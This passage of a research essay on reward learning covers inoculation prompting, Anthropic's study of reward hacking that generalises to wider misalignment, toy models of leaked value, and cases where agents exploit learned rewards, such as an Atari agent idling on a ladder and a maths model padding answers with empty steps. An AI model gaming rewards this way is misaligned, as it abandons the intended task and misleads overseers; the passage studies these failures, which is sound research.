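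Leakage was lower when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained it on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation instruction then triggered misalignment in 11.6% of its responses if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. When it had written them itself, similar or opposite instructions triggered no misalignment. Training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced leakage, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

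### Newer versions of inoculation

Two methods from 2026 try to make the gate narrower. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer can identify a few clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean. They repeated these to make up a quarter of the training set and paired them with various ordinary instructions, including one that directly contradicted the inoculation. All other examples kept the inoculation instruction.

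This reduced leakage in all six of their experiments and on average preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the same examples equally often but put the inoculation instruction on all of them, the model leaked more and learned less of the wanted behaviour. Leakage also rose substantially when some of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted behaviour, but leaving clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm. A developer who labels training mazes for a similar purpose should therefore include a maze as a correct example only when its label is certain.

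In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They train one adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour and freeze it. With it attached, they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour during the second round, the second can fit the data while learning less of that behaviour.

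Because the method doesn't depend on an instruction, it also works for behaviours that no instruction can produce, such as writing in a cipher that the model doesn't yet know. Riché and colleagues found that the basic version led to fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but also preserved less of the wanted behaviour. Two variants preserved more of it but let through more of the unwanted behaviour. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best available compromises, but the uncertainty was too large to tell how much better they were.

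### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning, or earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. These models also became misaligned more broadly, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. MacDiarmid's team then gave them safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out work on its own.

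After the safety training, the behaviour remained only in a context that the training hadn't covered. Reward hacking is closer to the key example than insecure code is, because the model learned it as a way of earning reward. But these results also concern behaviour and don't show what any value function had learned about hacking in chat or agentic work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation and reported that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. They tested the models without the training instruction, so this figure doesn't show how much misalignment would return if a user wrote something similar. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared behavior with and without the instruction in a small reinforcement-learning task, using two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models exploited the loophole almost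 every time with the instruction and hardly ever without it. The comparison didn't include prompts that merely resemble the instruction, which is where confinement failed in the fine-tuned models.

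## How much leaked value does harm

In most of the experiments so far, better training data reduced a misplaced value or behaviour without removing it. A small remaining error often changes nothing if it is in an estimate of future reward, but it can be much worse if it is in the reward itself, because the agent collects it again at every step.

### Opening the chest or keeping the key

Suppose an agent holds a key beside the only chest. It can open the chest for a reward of 1, which ends the game, or keep the key. Keeping the key should earn nothing, but some of the key's value has leaked into the reward, so the agent receives e for every step it waits. If a reward one step later counts γ times as much (γ is the discount factor), waiting forever is worth

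e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 100e, so a leak above 0.01 makes waiting look better than opening the chest, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.

| Discount factor | Worth of waiting forever | Leak that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100e | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000e | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000e | 0.0001 |

Waiting n steps and then opening the chest is worth γⁿ + (1 − γⁿ) · e/(1 − γ), a weighted average of the values of opening it at once and never opening it. The agent therefore either opens the chest at once or waits as long as it can. If it waits and knows that the game ends after 100 steps, it will open the chest on the last one, so the only harm is a delay.

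The more an agent cares about the distant future, the less leakage it can tolerate. In the two-feature model trained with 1% useless keys, the value left on a useless key drops below 0.01 after about 7,800 updates, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 4,600 more. If this leftover value acted as a reward, a longer horizon would require considerably longer training.

### When only the estimate is wrong

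Suppose the reward is correct and the value function overrates a spare key by 0.3. If the agent must choose between that key and a chest worth 1, it still picks the chest, so the error does no harm. An error in a value estimate changes a choice only when it exceeds the difference in value between the options.

Some gaps are small, though. If the agent can fetch the spare key first and open the chest afterwards, the detour only delays the reward. At γ = 0.99, the agent will go up to 26 steps out of its way, losing up to 23% of the chest's value. The agents that over-collected keys mostly made this kind of mistake.

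The gap between opening the chest now and opening it one step later is only 0.01. A value function that overrates waiting by slightly more than that will also make the agent wait, and if nothing corrects the estimate, the agent will make the same choice at every step. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage. If every value estimate is within ε of the truth and every reward estimate within α, an agent that always takes the action that looks best loses at most

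(2γε + 2α) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 that is 198ε + 200α, so in the worst case the two kinds of error are almost equally dangerous.

They differ in what happens when learning continues. Say the agent rates waiting at 1.5 and opening the chest at 1. After a step of waiting, temporal-difference learning compares the 1.5 with what followed, which was no reward and another situation rated at 1.5, discounted to 1.485. If each update replaces the old estimate completely, the estimate falls by 1% per step and drops below 1 after 41 steps. If each update moves it only a tenth of the way, this takes about 400. With a leaked reward of 0.02, the same update gives 0.02 + 1.485 = 1.505, and the estimate climbs towards 2. Experience corrects the value error but confirms the reward error. (Without discounting, waiting would not correct the value error either.)

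*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) gives a more general reason why leaked value can be harmless. It compares two learners that keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation. One starts with an extra amount Φ(s) on all the actions in situation s. The other starts without it but receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, and they choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates.

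In the key example, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 once the game is over. The second learner then loses 0.005 for each step of waiting, a discounted total of 0.5 if it waits forever, and it loses 0.5 when it opens the chest. Waiting is worth −0.5 and opening the chest 0.5, so the gap is still 1. The agent loses whatever reward it gained from the leaked value, and it can't gain reward overall by repeating a loop.

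*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. In a neural network, training on useful keys can also keep restoring the extra value, so it is more than a starting point.

### A reward that mixes in the means

Marklund and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour can become as bad as possible when its reward includes even a little value for a means to an end. Their example has three situations. In the common one, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it receives −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common situation. Performance is measured by average reward per step, without discounting.

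With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Now suppose a faulty reward function pays M/20, here 5, at the instrumental goal and is correct everywhere else. By that measure staying earns 5 per step and the round trip only 1.03, so an agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays forever. Staying wins whenever the faulty reward for the means exceeds

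εM / (1 + ε),

which is 0.99 here. The rarity of the terminal goal lowers the threshold much as a discount factor close to 1 did for the key.

They define the degree of conflation, β, by mixing the true reward r with the value V, which measures how much reward a situation leads to:

faulty reward = (1 − β) r + βV,

up to a change of scale and an added constant. With the numbers above, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than that of the common situation, so a β just above 0.02 is enough to keep the agent there. They proved that for any β above zero, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst possible outcome.

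An environment is this sensitive when the agent can't visit the highly rewarding situations often, but can easily stay in, or keep returning to, others that have high value and give well below the average reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose reward function gives some reward for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and the reward stops, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real reward functions to mix means and ends less neatly than the formula does.

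The means in these examples is useful the whole time, so confining its value to the proper context would not help. If a learned reward contains the gated feature "key held and chest still closed", it rewards the agent only until the chest is opened, which gives the agent a reason to wait. A reward for holding a key in any context could do less damage, because an agent with two keys and one chest would still be rewarded for holding a key after opening the chest. A larger network that learned the condition perfectly could therefore make this problem worse.

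### Which agents make which error

Ordinary value-based agents get their reward from the environment, so leaked value affects only their estimates. Those errors matter when the options are close in value, and further experience tends to correct them if it includes the relevant situations. In PPO agents, a wrong value estimate affects behaviour only through training.

Agents trained on a learned reward model are exposed to the more dangerous error. Developers often train such a model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People consider both the reward inside each clip and where the clip is leading, but these developers assume they judge only the reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps from the same situation by both reward and where the steps lead, and the comparisons link all the situations, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals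 the value function plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with reward models learned from clips of about 1.7 seconds. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agents in three games found loopholes, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, as Marklund and colleagues recount, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting loopholes only with frozen reward models, because when comparisons continued during training, the new labels could mark the behaviour as bad. So a reward error can be corrected too, but only through new feedback, since the agent's own rewards reinforce the mistake.

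Language models trained to solve mathematics problems have made the same mistake. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters for correct answers and also for each step of its reasoning. To train the step scorer, they had another model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as good if any attempt succeeded. The score is therefore close to a value estimate, and using it as a reward treats a means as an end. The model learned to add pointless steps, some only a word or an emoji. A step consisting only of the word "nothing" scored 0.13. A correct answer scored 5, so 39 such steps gave more reward than solving the problem.

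Accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 30.58% when training rewarded only correct answers and 11.16% when step scores were added to the reward. Gao and colleagues then rewarded each step with its score minus the next step's score, so that the total equaled the first step's score regardless of the number of steps. Accuracy recovered to 30.68%. As in Wiewiora's result, the intermediate terms cancel, so repeating steps earns no extra reward.

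*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the harm to adding up the scores for each step. Its scorer rated steps for correctness and gave high scores to the opening remarks in which a model thinks about a problem. Models trained on the summed scores learned to think without solving anything. When a solution's score was instead the score of its worst step, models did about as well as those trained on correct answers, with 30% as many training steps. For the key, this rule would reduce the value of a long wait from 100e to e and raise the threshold from 0.01 to 1. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports repetitive text and falling accuracy under step rewards, and avoided both by tying each reward to the final outcome. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat identical ones.

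Agents that plan towards learned goals can make either error, depending on how they score a plan. If the agent adds up a score for every predicted step, a small leak accumulates as it does in a reward. If it scores only the situation at the end of the plan, a leak changes its choice only by exceeding the difference in value between the endings, so the agent still prefers "chest opened" at 1 to "key held" at 0.02. But a wide search favours plans that the agent happens to overrate. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest error averages 1.5 standard deviations among ten plans and 4.9 among a million. An agent that searches more thoroughly therefore needs a more accurate score.

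### Many partial values

Shard theorists would object that these examples assume an agent that maximizes a single quantity, while they expect agents to have many partial values. Small errors in such values shift decisions only a little. For example, one student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both do well at school. An agent that can foresee its own thinking would also avoid plans that it expects to fool its values, since those plans don't achieve what it cares about.

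An agent like this does handle the key well. Suppose the chest influences its decision with a strength of 1 and the key with a strength of 0.02, and it chooses actions in proportion to those strengths. It then waits an average of 0.02 steps before opening the chest, so the loss is negligible. It never adds up the key's influence over future steps, the calculation that made a leak of 0.02 disastrous.

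But training affects how strong those influences become. If the training reward contains the leak, waiting one step and then opening the chest earns 0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01 instead of 1. Training that strengthens whichever behaviour earns more will gradually favour waiting, even if the agent itself doesn't maximize anything. A 1% gain is easily lost in noise, so an agent that already opens chests promptly might keep doing so for a long time. The objection is therefore stronger for errors that arise inside the agent than for errors in the reward that trains it.

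Limiting each value also helps, though it doesn't change the threshold. If the key stops providing value after ten steps, an agent with a leak of 0.02 still waits those ten steps before opening the chest, so it loses 9.6% of the reward instead of all of it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that such errors are often mild. They assumed that people judge clips by how far each action falls short of the best one available. A reward model trained on these judgements learns to score the best action 0 and the others below 0. If the scores are exact, using them as rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because no loop can score more than 0. For the key, waiting scores −0.01, so it becomes worthwhile only if the error exceeds 0.01.

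In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using the learned scores as rewards instead of taking the highest-scoring action changed performance in only 75. Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of the change from whether any loop had a positive total reward, in which case the agent would never finish, and were right in 73 of the 75 runs. They conclude that using the scores as rewards is not ruinous on average, but warn that it often biases agents towards finishing or never finishing. Adding examples of what follows the end of a task, where every step earns 0, moved the best scores closer to 0.
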